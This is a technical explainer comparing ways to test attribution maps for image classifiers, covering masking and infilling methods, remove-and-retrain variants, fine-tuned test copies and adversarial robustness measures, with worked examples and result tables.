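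Two metrics can rank explanation methods differently even when they use the same masked pictures. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) measured both the deletion area and the correlation between each region's importance and the fall in the classifier's score when that region is hidden. On ResNet-50 and photographs of birds, RISE had the highest correlation of six methods (0.57, with the others between 0.31 and 0.36) but only the fourth-best deletion area. The corresponding correlations for insertion were all slightly negative.

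In November 2026, Shanklin and colleagues showed with a small example that such reversals need not come from noise or odd masks. A model has four features and a score of 20 on the full input. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different importance values to the features:

| Importance of the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
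|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the importance an explanation gives a feature and the drop from removing that feature alone, so the explanation in the top row has a perfect score by definition. The other two scores come from keeping or removing the two features that each explanation ranks highest. Each of the three scores ranks a different explanation first.

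This happens because the third and fourth features are largely redundant with each other. Removing the third or fourth alone lowers the score by only 2 or 1, respectively, but removing both lowers it by 19, more than the 14 for removing the first two together. Even with this redundancy, adding a feature never lowers the model's score.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the three scores is mistaken. The word "faithful" doesn't specify which comparison with the model matters, so the person using the explanation has to choose one and defend the choice. An auditor needs comprehensiveness to check whether a diagnosis depended on the metal token in the corner of an X-ray, and sufficiency to check whether the token alone could produce the diagnosis.

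## Can evidence be removed without an artificial mask?

To check whether a diagnosis depended on the metal token in an X-ray, an auditor has to remove the token without adding anything else that could change the output. The auditor can fill the gap with something less conspicuous than a black patch, such as colours from the surroundings or generated content, or change the network's calculations to exclude the hidden pixels. Both approaches can have side effects, but the best methods avoid much of the distortion that black masks cause.

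### Filling the gap from its surroundings

Filling the region with the training set's mean colour is less extreme than filling it with black, but it still leaves a flat patch with a clear outline. Blurring the region softens the outline but can leave the content recognisable. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that the score may then hardly change, even if the network relies heavily on that content.

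Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, estimate each missing pixel from its neighbours instead, which discards the hidden content. This is the filling step of ROAD, the test on which trivial maps scored badly in Domeniconi and colleagues' comparison. For a missing pixel in row i and column j,

x(i, j) = (1/6) × (sum of the four pixels that share a side with it) + (1/12) × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

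The weights add up to one. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, they appear in each other's equations as unknowns, and the software solves all the equations together. Suppose a patch of sky brightens from left to right, with columns at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and two pixels, a and b, are missing side by side from the middle columns. Then

a = (b + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4)/6 + (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6)/12

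b = (a + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6)/6 + (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.8)/12

The solution, a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, continues the gradient exactly. ROAD then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the filled pixels by their exact fit to the equation.

ROAD's filling is meant to hide the shape of the mask, which can reveal the class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which showed where the top-ranked pixels were but not what they contained. One set of masks came from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the picture. The network trained on those masks reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for one trained on the full pictures. When removed pixels were given a flat fill, a small network could tell them from original ones with hardly any errors. ROAD's filling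 made this much harder.

The new filling also made the test more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a flat fill, the two rankings were essentially unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.01. With ROAD's filling, the correlation was 0.58. Retraining the network at each step gave similar figures, −0.01 with the flat fill and 0.61 with ROAD's. Among four versions of Integrated Gradients, for instance, the smoothed version was the worst in one removal order and the best in the other with the flat fill, but the best in both with ROAD's.

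This suggests that the flat fill caused much of the conflict, but it doesn't prove that the new ranking is correct. The two orders can also disagree for good reasons, since one version of a map may be better at finding irrelevant pixels and another at finding important ones. Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement may not be desirable. Most of their evidence comes from pictures only 32 pixels wide, though larger photographs of food gave similar results. When the hole is large, the equation fills it with a smooth smear that lacks the surrounding texture and may be unlike the images the network was trained on.

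### Generated content

An image generator can supply the missing texture. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, use one to estimate what a classifier would output if it had no information about a region. If r is the hidden region and the generator proposes several fillings that suit the rest of the picture, then

p(class | picture without r) = average of p(class | rest of the picture + filling)

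One experiment compared ways of filling in pixels removed at random from 1,000 ImageNet photographs, on the assumption that enough evidence for the class should remain. The classifier gave the correct class a higher probability when the gaps were filled with generated content than with the mean colour, a blur or random colours.

Chang and colleagues also used the generator to make attribution maps. They could search for the smallest region whose removal lowers the class score, or for the smallest region that keeps the score high when the generator replaces everything else. The first search produced more artefacts because a change can lower the score by raising the probability of any of ImageNet's 999 other classes, which adversarial attacks also exploit. Misleading changes that support one particular class are harder to find, so Chang and colleagues chose the second search.

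They then checked the maps without filling anything. They cropped each photograph to the smallest box around the highlighted region, enlarged the crop to full size and ran the classifier again. The score combines the box's share of the picture with the class probability on the crop:

score = log(max(area, 0.05)) − log(p(class | crop))

Lower scores are better, so the best maps mark a small box from which the classifier can still recognise the class. Maps made with the strongest generator scored −0.02, compared with 0.84 for those made with the mean colour and 0.77 for those made with a blur. Boxes that people drew around the objects scored 0.39. Cropping needs no replacement value, but it changes the size of the object and works only for rectangular regions.

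A generator may also put the evidence back. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog's snout, which a generator may well redraw because a snout is what most likely belongs there. In the earlier husky example, the class score was 0.90 with the muzzle visible and 0.30 with it hidden. If the generator paints a husky's muzzle in eight of ten fillings, the average score is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78, so the measured drop is 0.12 instead of 0.60.

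This smaller drop is correct in one sense, because the rest of the dog makes the muzzle predictable and so the muzzle adds little information. But a concealment test is supposed to show whether the classifier used the muzzle, not whether someone could have guessed what it looked like. A classifier that used only the muzzle could keep its label because the generator had drawn another one. An unchanged label after generated filling is therefore weak evidence against a map.

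Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their generator limits their method, and they expect the method to improve as generators do. Better generators should produce more natural pictures, but they may also be better at restoring the missing muzzle. In the 2026 conference paper *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues object that a tester who uses a generator loses precise control over what changes in the picture.

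### Pixels from a paired photograph

Sometimes a real picture can supply the missing content. If x is the picture under test, M is a mask that is 1 in the hidden region, and x_source is a matching picture without the evidence, the tester computes

x_new = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ x_source

The marker swaps in the COVID-19 study similarly moved real markers from one X-ray to another. Paired replacement suits AI-edited photographs particularly well, because the original photograph shows what was there before the edit. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that distinguish real product-review photographs from AI-generated ones. The researchers could not use a generator to fill the gaps, because it would add the traces that the detectors are meant to detect.

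The team collected 368 sets, each with an original photograph, an edited version and a mask of the region the editing tool was instructed to change. According to the appendix, the paper adopts paired replacement, but it provides no results for that method because all the reported removal tests use a blur, apart from one additional run with the mean colour.

In its data, however, the editing tools often changed pixels outside the requested region. In the 183 photographs edited with OpenAI's image model, a median of 34.5 per cent of the changed area lay outside the mask, compared with 1.14 per cent for the Flux model and 0.19 per cent for Bria. If a tester copied back only the masked region, traces of the edit could remain elsewhere, and the detector's classification might not change even if the attribution map had correctly located the edited object.

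The blur tests included three control maps that did not depend on the detector: random values, a central blob and object outlines. An attribution method passed if removing its highest-ranked regions lowered the detector's score more than random removal did, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference entirely above zero. On the team's final detector, 12 of 15 methods passed on 200 edited photographs and 8 passed on 60 wholly generated images. Neither the central blob nor the object outlines passed on either set.

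An earlier detector had labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no explanation method passed the removal test on the edited photographs with that detector. Such a test can hardly rank explanations when the evidence does not affect the model's output.

Patch-by-patch occlusion, one of the two leading methods on the edited photographs, makes its maps by blurring patches. Kuturin and colleagues acknowledge that the blur test favours such methods. On the earlier detector, three methods did worse on average than random removal, but they did better than it when the test's fill was changed to the mean colour. All the confidence intervals included zero, so chance could explain the reversal.

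### Leaving pixels out of a convolutional network

A tester can change how the network processes the gap rather than find a better fill. Balasubramanian and Feizi do this with layer masking, which passes the mask through the network along with the picture.

1. Set the hidden cells to zero, then fill those nearest the visible area with averages of their neighbours. This border is as wide as the next layer's filter.
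2. Run the layer.
3. Update the mask so that an output cell counts as visible if any of its inputs did.
4. Repeat for the following layers.
5. When the network averages each feature map over the whole grid, divide the result by the visible share of the grid.

The last step stops hidden cells from lowering a feature's average. If half the grid is hidden and a feature has a value of 0.8 in every visible cell, the plain average is 0.4. Dividing by 0.5, the visible fraction of the grid, restores it to 0.8.

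With this method, ResNet-50 stayed above 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet when up to half of each picture was removed in random patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Its average accuracy over the whole course of removal was 57.7 per cent, compared with 24.0 per cent for grey patches and 18.1 per cent for black ones. The three methods hid the same share of each picture, so the large gap must come mainly from how they hid it.

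With black patches, hiding patches in random order had lowered accuracy more than hiding the most important ones first. Layer masking also corrected this problem. Hiding the most important patches first lowered accuracy more, as it should, to an average of 0.484 compared with 0.577 for random order.

A picture with pieces cut out may still be unfamiliar to a network trained on complete rectangles. Layer masking also still relies partly on replacement values, because the averages in its first step are guesses at the missing content. The visible area grows at each layer, so these guesses can eventually fill a small gap. The best masking method also depends on how the network was trained. For a ResNet-50 trained on images with grey blocks, ordinary grey or black masks gave average accuracy comparable to or higher than layer masking.

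### Leaving patches out of a vision transformer

A vision transformer can leave out patches of an image without filling the gaps in the grid. In each layer, every token combines information from the others in proportions called attention weights, which add up to one. Attention masking sets the weights of hidden patches to zero and rescales the rest. If a token draws on three patches with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, hiding the first changes the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4.

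Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens for the hidden image patches at the start. In a standard transformer, masking those tokens in every layer gives the visible tokens the same values. Masking them only in later layers is not enough, because the visible tokens already contain information from the hidden ones by then.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* states that dropping tokens causes no missingness bias. Jain and colleagues claim only that it substantially reduces the bias, and their evidence supports no more than that. Some bias could remain, for example, if a transformer trained on complete images has learned to work with 196 patches and behaves differently when it receives only 50.

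Filling the region with a simple value within the model's normal range can work nearly as well as attention masking. In the breast MRI study, filling with the darkest value in the same scan separated Grad-CAM from random order almost as clearly as attention masking did. Attention masking can remove only whole patches, so an auditor could not use it to remove a small metal token without also removing the tissue in the same patch.

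### ConvAD

*Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) proposes ConvAD, a way to make convolutional networks similarly ignore hidden regions. The method works on a trained network without further training. It takes the intact picture and a mask that is 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones.

1. Run the first convolution on the picture.
2. Slide a window of the same size over the mask to find what fraction of each output cell's inputs is visible.
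3. Set the new mask to 1 where that fraction is greater than a threshold τ, and to 0 elsewhere.
4. Before the next convolution, multiply the cells' activity by the new mask, which switches off every cell marked 0.
5. Continue through the network in this way, also updating the mask whenever another operation, such as pooling, changes the size of the grid.

Chanchal and colleagues prove that a network modified with ConvAD gives exactly the same output as the original when nothing is hidden. This does not show that the output for an incomplete picture is free of artefacts.

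At the edge of the mask, some windows cover both visible and hidden pixels. Consider a row of six pixels in which the first three are visible, and a window three pixels wide:

| Centre of window | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible fraction | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Kept if τ = 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kept if τ = 0.5 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kept if τ = 2/3 | Yes | No | No | No |

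All the paper's experiments use τ = 0. At this setting, the cell centred on pixel 4 stays on, although two of its three inputs are hidden. In the published algorithm, the first convolution runs on the intact picture, so the original values of those two pixels leak into the result. Raising τ to 2/3 stops the leak but also discards the cell centred on pixel 3, even though pixel 3 is visible. The usable area then shrinks by another cell at each similar layer.

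The problem is worse if the hidden pixels are scattered, because nearly every window may contain both hidden and visible pixels. ConvAD is therefore better suited to hiding one solid region than to computing a deletion curve by removing individual pixels.

ConvAD sets the cells it switches off to zero. Zeros next to visible content can produce the bright edge that Balasubramanian and Feizi found in ResNet-50, and ConvAD has no border of averages to prevent it. Chanchal and colleagues say that their method keeps the input within the model's normal range, but the activity inside the network may still be abnormal.

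The study used ConvAD to find explanations, not to test existing ones. In most comparisons, the classifier more often kept the same class for ConvAD's regions on plain backgrounds than for regions found with fixed fill values. A later section examines this test. But ConvAD's regions were larger in nearly every comparison, by up to 19.5 per cent, which may have made them easier to recognise. The study did not check whether ConvAD makes concealment tests more reliable.

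### Matching the replacement to the explanation

A more natural replacement can also make the test unfair. Cai and colleagues point out that most attribution methods measure importance relative to a baseline, which represents the absence of a feature. Integrated Gradients, for example, often starts from a black image, so its scores show how much each pixel contributes compared with black. A test that uses a different replacement value makes a different comparison. Cai and colleagues raise this objection to ROAD's filling and to generated content in tests that retrain the model, but it applies equally without retraining.

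Suppose a toy model's class score is x₁ + 3x₂, where x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.5 are the brightnesses of two pixels. Compared with black, the first pixel contributes 0.9 and the second 1.5. Compared with mid-grey (0.5), the first contributes 0.4 and the second nothing. Both explanations are correct, but they rank the pixels in opposite orders. If a tester replaces the second pixel, which the black-baseline map ranks highest, with mid-grey, the score does not change because that pixel is already mid-grey, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the map had failed.

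The objection does not apply in the same way to methods such as Grad-CAM, which do not compare the picture with a baseline image. Matching also has a drawback, because the map and the test then share masking artefacts, as SHAPE and the deletion test may.

Maps made with the same replacement as the test do not always score better than other maps, either. Balasubramanian and Feizi made one set of LIME maps with grey patches and another with layer masking, then tested both by covering the 20 highest-ranked patches with grey. Accuracy fell to 0.609 for the maps made with grey and to 0.334, a better score, for those made with layer masking.

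A matched test checks whether the map is accurate for its own comparison, which may not be the one the user cares about. An auditor who suspects the metal token wants to compare the X-ray with the same X-ray without the token, not with one that has a black square in the corner.

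## Does retraining on masked images solve the problem?

A tester can make masks familiar to a network by training it on masked images, instead of making the masks less conspicuous. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) presents a test based on this idea, called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain".

1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every picture in the training and test sets.
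2. In each picture, replace the highest-ranked t per cent of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures, and repeat for other values of t.

In ROAR, the lower the retrained model's accuracy, the better the attribution method. ROAR gives one result for a method on a whole dataset, so it doesn't measure the quality of a single map.

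One experiment shows why retraining seemed necessary. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each ImageNet picture, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on such pictures reached 63.53 per cent. The pictures therefore still contained most of the information, but the original network could not use it.

Under ROAR, three popular methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did worse than random order on all three datasets and at every level of removal. They did no better than an edge detector, which ignores the model. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, did not help either. Its variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random order.

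### A different model

ROAR tests a different network from the one that the maps explain. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels carried information about the label that the new network could not find elsewhere. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ, but argue that the pixels were then very likely informative to the original network too. This does not follow, because the original network may have ignored that information.

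ROAR can also make the opposite error and penalise a correct map. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies entirely on the metal token in the corner, and a map correctly highlights it. If the tester removes the token from every picture, the new network may learn to use the lungs instead and be almost as accurate, so ROAR would give the map a low score.

A mask can even score well without containing any information about a model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, erased 90 per cent of each photograph in a set of bird images, as either one random rectangle or scattered random pixels. The retrained networks reached 5.3 per cent accuracy with the rectangle and 62.0 per cent with the scattered pixels. Without retraining, scattered masks had often done more damage than compact ones, so retraining reverses the effect of the mask's shape instead of removing it.

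Song and colleagues also found that blurring the attribution maps improved their average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and their ROAD score in 78 of 81. They prove that blurring cannot add information about the model, but it can still make a noisy map more accurate, just as averaging several noisy readings improves a measurement. This result is therefore weaker evidence against ROAR than the rectangle is. The preference for compact masks may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the picture.

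### Pixels with negative scores

Cai and colleagues blame ROAR's poor results on residual information, which is evidence that remains after the removal and that the new network learns to use. Some of this evidence is redundant, and some consists of features the original network never learned. Their main concern, however, is what they call the sign issue.

Many maps give negative scores to pixels that count against the class. ROAR removes pixels from the top of the ranking, so it removes strongly negative ones last, and these may lie on the object. For example, a handwritten 7 contains a stroke that looks like a 1 and so counts against "7". When Cai and colleagues removed the highest-ranked 90 per cent of pixels from one such picture, the remaining negative pixels formed a 1.

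Across a whole dataset, this creates a new clue. ROAR removes the stroke from pictures of 1s, where it has a high score, but leaves it in pictures of 7s, where its score is negative. A stroke that looks like a 1 now indicates a 7, and a retrained network can learn this rule. Cai and colleagues prove, for a simplified case and with an approximation, that a shared feature becomes more informative in this way. The gain would be small if only a few 7s contained the stroke.

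If the map explains the probability instead of the logit, a pixel that raises the logit for a class can still have a negative score. Suppose the husky and malamute logits are both 2 without a certain patch of fur, and the patch raises them by 0.5 and 2, respectively. With only these two classes, the patch raises the husky logit but lowers the husky probability from 0.50 to 0.18. Negative scores on the object are therefore not necessarily a fault in the map.

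Hooker and colleagues' results fit this account. When they removed the signs of the three popular methods' scores by squaring them, the methods went from performing worse than a random ordering to performing slightly better. Because the gain was small, the sign issue is unlikely to be the only cause.

### Keeping the top pixels instead

Cai and colleagues recommend the reverse test, keep and retrain (KEAR), which removes the lowest-ranked pixels, so higher accuracy indicates a better explanation. Hooker and colleagues had tried this and found that it hardly distinguished between methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the earlier comparison mixed signed maps with squared ones, which made ROAR look better at telling methods apart than it was.

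Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Keep and fine-tune (KAFT) trains the original network a little further on the altered pictures instead of starting from scratch. KAFT-C adjusts only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into logits. It uses 10 per cent of the training pictures and 10 per cent of the training rounds, which makes it about 100 times faster than KEAR.

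The table shows accuracy, in per cent, after removing 90 per cent of the pixels. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and STL-10 each contain photographs in ten classes.

| Test and dataset | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR (lower is better), MNIST | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| ROAR, CIFAR-10 | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| ROAR, STL-10 | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
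| KEAR (higher is better), MNIST | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| KEAR, CIFAR-10 | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| KEAR, STL-10 | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |
| KAFT-C (higher is better), MNIST | 32.87 | 59.15 | 74.22 | 96.47 |
| KAFT-C, CIFAR-10 | 19.12 | 19.81 | 23.89 | 31.57 |
| KAFT-C, STL-10 | 15.30 | 19.23 | 19.59 | 36.26 |

Every method looks worse than random order under ROAR but better when the top pixels are kept. Integrated Gradients does best in every test that keeps them, although its lead under KEAR on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the variation between training runs.

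However, a retrained network can also learn from the shape of the mask, as Rong and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10. The 83.86 per cent for Integrated Gradients under KEAR may therefore be due in large part to the outline of the kept pixels. KAFT-C should limit this problem, because the final layer can use only features that the network already computes.

KAFT-C measures how useful the kept pixels are to the network's existing features, so it still does not test how the original network made its decision. Suppose the X-ray classifier's earlier layers respond to both the token and the lungs, but its final layer uses only the token. A map that wrongly highlights the lungs would keep them in the picture, and a newly adjusted final layer could learn to use them. The wrong map would then score well.

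### Two networks on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Cai and colleagues paired KAFT-C with an opposite test, which removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores before adjusting the final layer. They plotted each test's accuracy against the share of pixels removed and measured the area between the two curves. With Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 and half the pixels removed, accuracy was 50.13 per cent in KAFT-C and 20.94 per cent in the removal test, a gap of 29 points. The gap is zero at both ends of the range and averages 21.50 points across it.

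| Method | ResNet-50 | SwinT (a vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient × input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

A method can have a positive score and still do worse than random order in one of the two tests. SmoothGrad scores 9.58 on ResNet-50, but keeping the half of the pixels it ranks highest gives an accuracy of 31.85 per cent, compared with 38.11 per cent for a random half.

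Integrated Gradients drops to 3.31 on SwinT, and Cai and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Much of the method's straight path from a blank image to the picture may cross a region where the gradients are not very informative. Effects may also cancel out along the path. For example, if both inputs of the function f = (x₁ − x₂)² rise together from 0 to 1, the output stays at 0, so Integrated Gradients gives both inputs a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. The smoothed version adds noise, which takes it off the straight path. It scores about the same on both networks, which fits the second explanation but does not prove it.

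Before the small-scale tests, Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat plain gradients, because of the theory behind each method. They present the match between this expectation and the results as evidence that the keep tests work. This evidence is weak, partly because the test's replacement value is also the baseline for Integrated Gradients, which gives that method an advantage. On SwinT, the methods did not rank in the expected order, and Cai and colleagues blamed the attribution method, not the test. They may be right, but if they count agreement with theory as support for the test and blame the method for any disagreement, no result could count against the test. Independent support would have to come from maps whose quality is known in advance.

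### Maps of known quality

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) added more and more noise to a good explanation map, producing a series of maps whose correct ranking was known. They used these maps to check their own test, also called F-Fidelity.

1. Copy the network and fine-tune the copy on pictures with random pixels blacked out, up to 10 per cent of each picture.
2. Take the highest-ranked pixels of the map under test.
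3. Remove a random half of them, but never more than 10 per cent of the picture, and check whether the copy still gives the correct label.
4. Repeat with other random selections and average the results.

The training masks do not depend on any attribution map, so one fine-tuned copy can test every attribution method, and it cannot learn from the masks which shapes go with which class. Masking also reduced accuracy much less after fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, blacking out 10 per cent of the pixels cut the original network's accuracy from 73.23 to 41.81 per cent, but the fine-tuned copy's accuracy fell only from 73.10 to 72.97 per cent.

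Zheng and colleagues then compared how different tests ranked the maps when they removed important pixels. A rank correlation of −1 means a test recovered the correct order, and 1 means it reversed the order. For noisy versions of Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary concealment scored 0.81, ROAR 0.99 (almost exactly backwards) and F-Fidelity −0.60. For SmoothGrad-Squared, the scores were −0.68, −0.66 and −1.00 respectively.

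Much of the improvement may come from removing fewer pixels. A version of the test that limits removal but skips fine-tuning also scored −1.00 for SmoothGrad-Squared, and matched F-Fidelity for both methods on a second dataset. Fine-tuning made a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where the version without it scored 0.20. Recovering the order of noisy copies of one map is also easier than ranking maps from different methods.

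The copy is still a different network from the original. Zheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning with larger masks made the copy more robust, but also made its predictions agree less often with the original's.

### Masks during ordinary training

A developer can avoid this mismatch by training the model on masked inputs before anyone uses or explains it. Hase, Xie and Bansal did this with text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). They object to testing an ordinary model because its response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on its random starting weights and on design choices, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

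One remedy, tested on text, adds a masked copy of every training example, with the same label but 50 to 95 per cent of the words hidden at random. This doubles the number of inputs in each training step. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, while accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points.

Explanations often scored worse on the new models. The comprehensiveness of the best explanation Hase and colleagues found by random search fell by up to 24 points. They argue that the earlier scores were too favorable because unfamiliar inputs easily push a model's confidence to 0 or 1. That is plausible, but the training may also have changed what the models rely on. Training a model to find the right label from whatever words remain can teach it to use several sources of evidence, so hiding one matters less.

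*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) makes training of this kind part of its definition of faithfulness. An explanation must predict what happens when someone changes the input in a way that the model's training covered. The paper's language model, Steerling-8B, learned by restoring hidden words, so the mask symbol appeared throughout its training.

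This condition rules out testing a network with black patches if it has never seen any. But training on one kind of mask may not prepare a network for another. An image classifier that has seen only scattered missing pixels could still respond strangely to a solid block. It is also hard to tell how much the masks reduce performance, because Steerling-8B has other features that make it easier to interpret, and these may affect performance too. It came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing.

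Madsen and colleagues say that their approach also applies to fine-tuning, but with weaker guarantees. A hospital could fine-tune its current classifier on masked scans and deploy the new version. Later explanations would describe the new version, and the old one's diagnoses would remain unexplained. A tester could instead fine-tune a copy just for the test, but this requires access to the network's weights and suitable training pictures, which an outside auditor may not have. The tester would also need to check that the copy and the original agree on intact scans. Even then, the two could reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, one from the token and the other from the lungs.

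## Can small adversarial perturbations replace the mask?

Small adversarial perturbations can be tested on the original network, without retraining it to make masked pictures familiar. The tester shifts each pixel of the husky's muzzle slightly, in whichever direction lowers the "husky" score most, rather than blanking the muzzle. If the model relied on the muzzle, these shifts should change the predicted class, while similar shifts in the snow should do little. The altered picture looks the same to a person and contains no patch, outline or fill colour.

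### The smallest change that alters the class

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, turn this idea into a measurement. If f(x) is the class that the model predicts for a picture x, S a set of pixels and δ a change to the picture, the robustness of S is

r(S) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with δ = 0 outside S

Here ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A good map should have a low r for the pixels it highlights and a high r for all the others. These two criteria loosely correspond to necessity and sufficiency, respectively.

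Suppose the husky logit leads the malamute logit by 0.5, and the lead depends linearly on four pixels. The lead's gradient is 4 and 3 for the two muzzle pixels, and 0.6 and 0.8 for the two snow pixels. In a linear model, r(S) is the lead divided by the Euclidean norm of the gradient within S, so r is 0.5/5 = 0.1 for the muzzle and 0.5/1 = 0.5 for the snow. A map that highlights the muzzle therefore does better on both criteria than a map that highlights the snow.

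The definition needs no replacement value, so it avoids the bias of black masks towards bright pixels. It can also detect when the absence of something is evidence. In one of Hsieh and colleagues' examples, the black area at the upper left of a handwritten 7, which a black mask would leave unchanged, matters because white pixels there would make the digit look like a 9.

The tester can also require the new label to be one particular class, which narrows the question to, for example, why the model chose 7 and not 9. If the alternative is a 2 instead, the important area of the same 7 moves to the lower right, because a horizontal stroke there would complete a 2.

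### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Computing r(S) exactly is NP-hard for modern networks, so Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack changes the image in many small steps that make the prediction worse, and after each step it resets any change outside S to zero. If it finds a change of size 0.3 that alters the class, r(S) is at most 0.3, but it could be lower because the attack may have missed a smaller change that also works.

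The estimate can therefore put two maps in the wrong order. If the true values for their highlighted regions are 0.10 and 0.12, but the attack finds changes of 0.16 and 0.12, the worse map appears better.

A successful small attack on the highlighted pixels proves that r is low there, but failing to find one on the remaining pixels does not prove that r is high, because the search may just have been weak. Verification methods can supply a lower bound on r by proving that no change below a certain size alters the class. Hsieh and colleagues decided against these methods because they are slow and often give bounds far below the true value.

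### Results on digits and photographs

Hsieh and colleagues varied the highlighted region from the top 5 to the top 45 per cent of pixels in each map, in steps of 5 points, and computed the area under the resulting curve of r. The table shows averages over 100 pictures from each dataset. SHAP estimates a pixel's average effect across many combinations of other pixels, and leave-one-out removes one feature at a time. Greedy-AS, the paper's own method, builds up a region step by step to optimise these criteria.

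| Method | MNIST, highlighted pixels (lower is better) | MNIST, other pixels (higher is better) | ImageNet, highlighted pixels | ImageNet, other pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 98.01 | 43.97 | 31.62 |
| Gradient | 91.72 | 88.00 | 45.53 | 27.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 91.97 | 85.98 | 46.28 | 26.01 |
| Expected Gradients | 91.05 | 93.24 | 48.82 | 26.88 |
| SHAP | 101.49 | 75.48 | 60.02 | 18.25 |
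| Leave-one-out | 104.38 | 74.14 | 58.46 | 22.29 |
| Random | 193.75 | 64.44 | 56.11 | 17.98 |

Greedy-AS ranks first in every column, as expected, since it optimises the score. However, its lead over plain gradients for highlighted pixels on ImageNet is not statistically significant.

More surprisingly, the random ranking beats both SHAP and leave-one-out for highlighted pixels on ImageNet. A third method, which searches for a mask that lowers the class score, does far worse still, at 158.01. The random ranking may do better because its pixels are scattered over the whole picture, so an attacker can alter some of every part, whereas a compact region offers fewer options. If so, the shape of the region affects this test too, even without a visible mask.

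When Hsieh and colleagues ran ordinary insertion tests on MNIST, the winning method again depended on the replacement value. With a black fill, Integrated Gradients, which used a black baseline, scored 803 against 502 for Greedy-AS. With a light grey fill (0.75), it scored 205 against 325.

The measurement is slow. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) had to reduce the number of samples to get the score and Greedy-AS to finish within hours, and they could not use either on chest X-rays 224 pixels wide. Hsieh and colleagues report that Greedy-AS takes about 136 seconds per ImageNet picture, compared with 0.02 seconds for a plain gradient map.

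### One brightness level per pixel

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, use a much cheaper test that works like an insertion curve.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, which measures how wrong the network is about the class, with respect to every pixel.
2. Add 1/255 to each pixel where the gradient is positive and subtract 1/255 where it is negative. This is one level of brightness in an ordinary 8-bit image, the smallest change that such a file can store.
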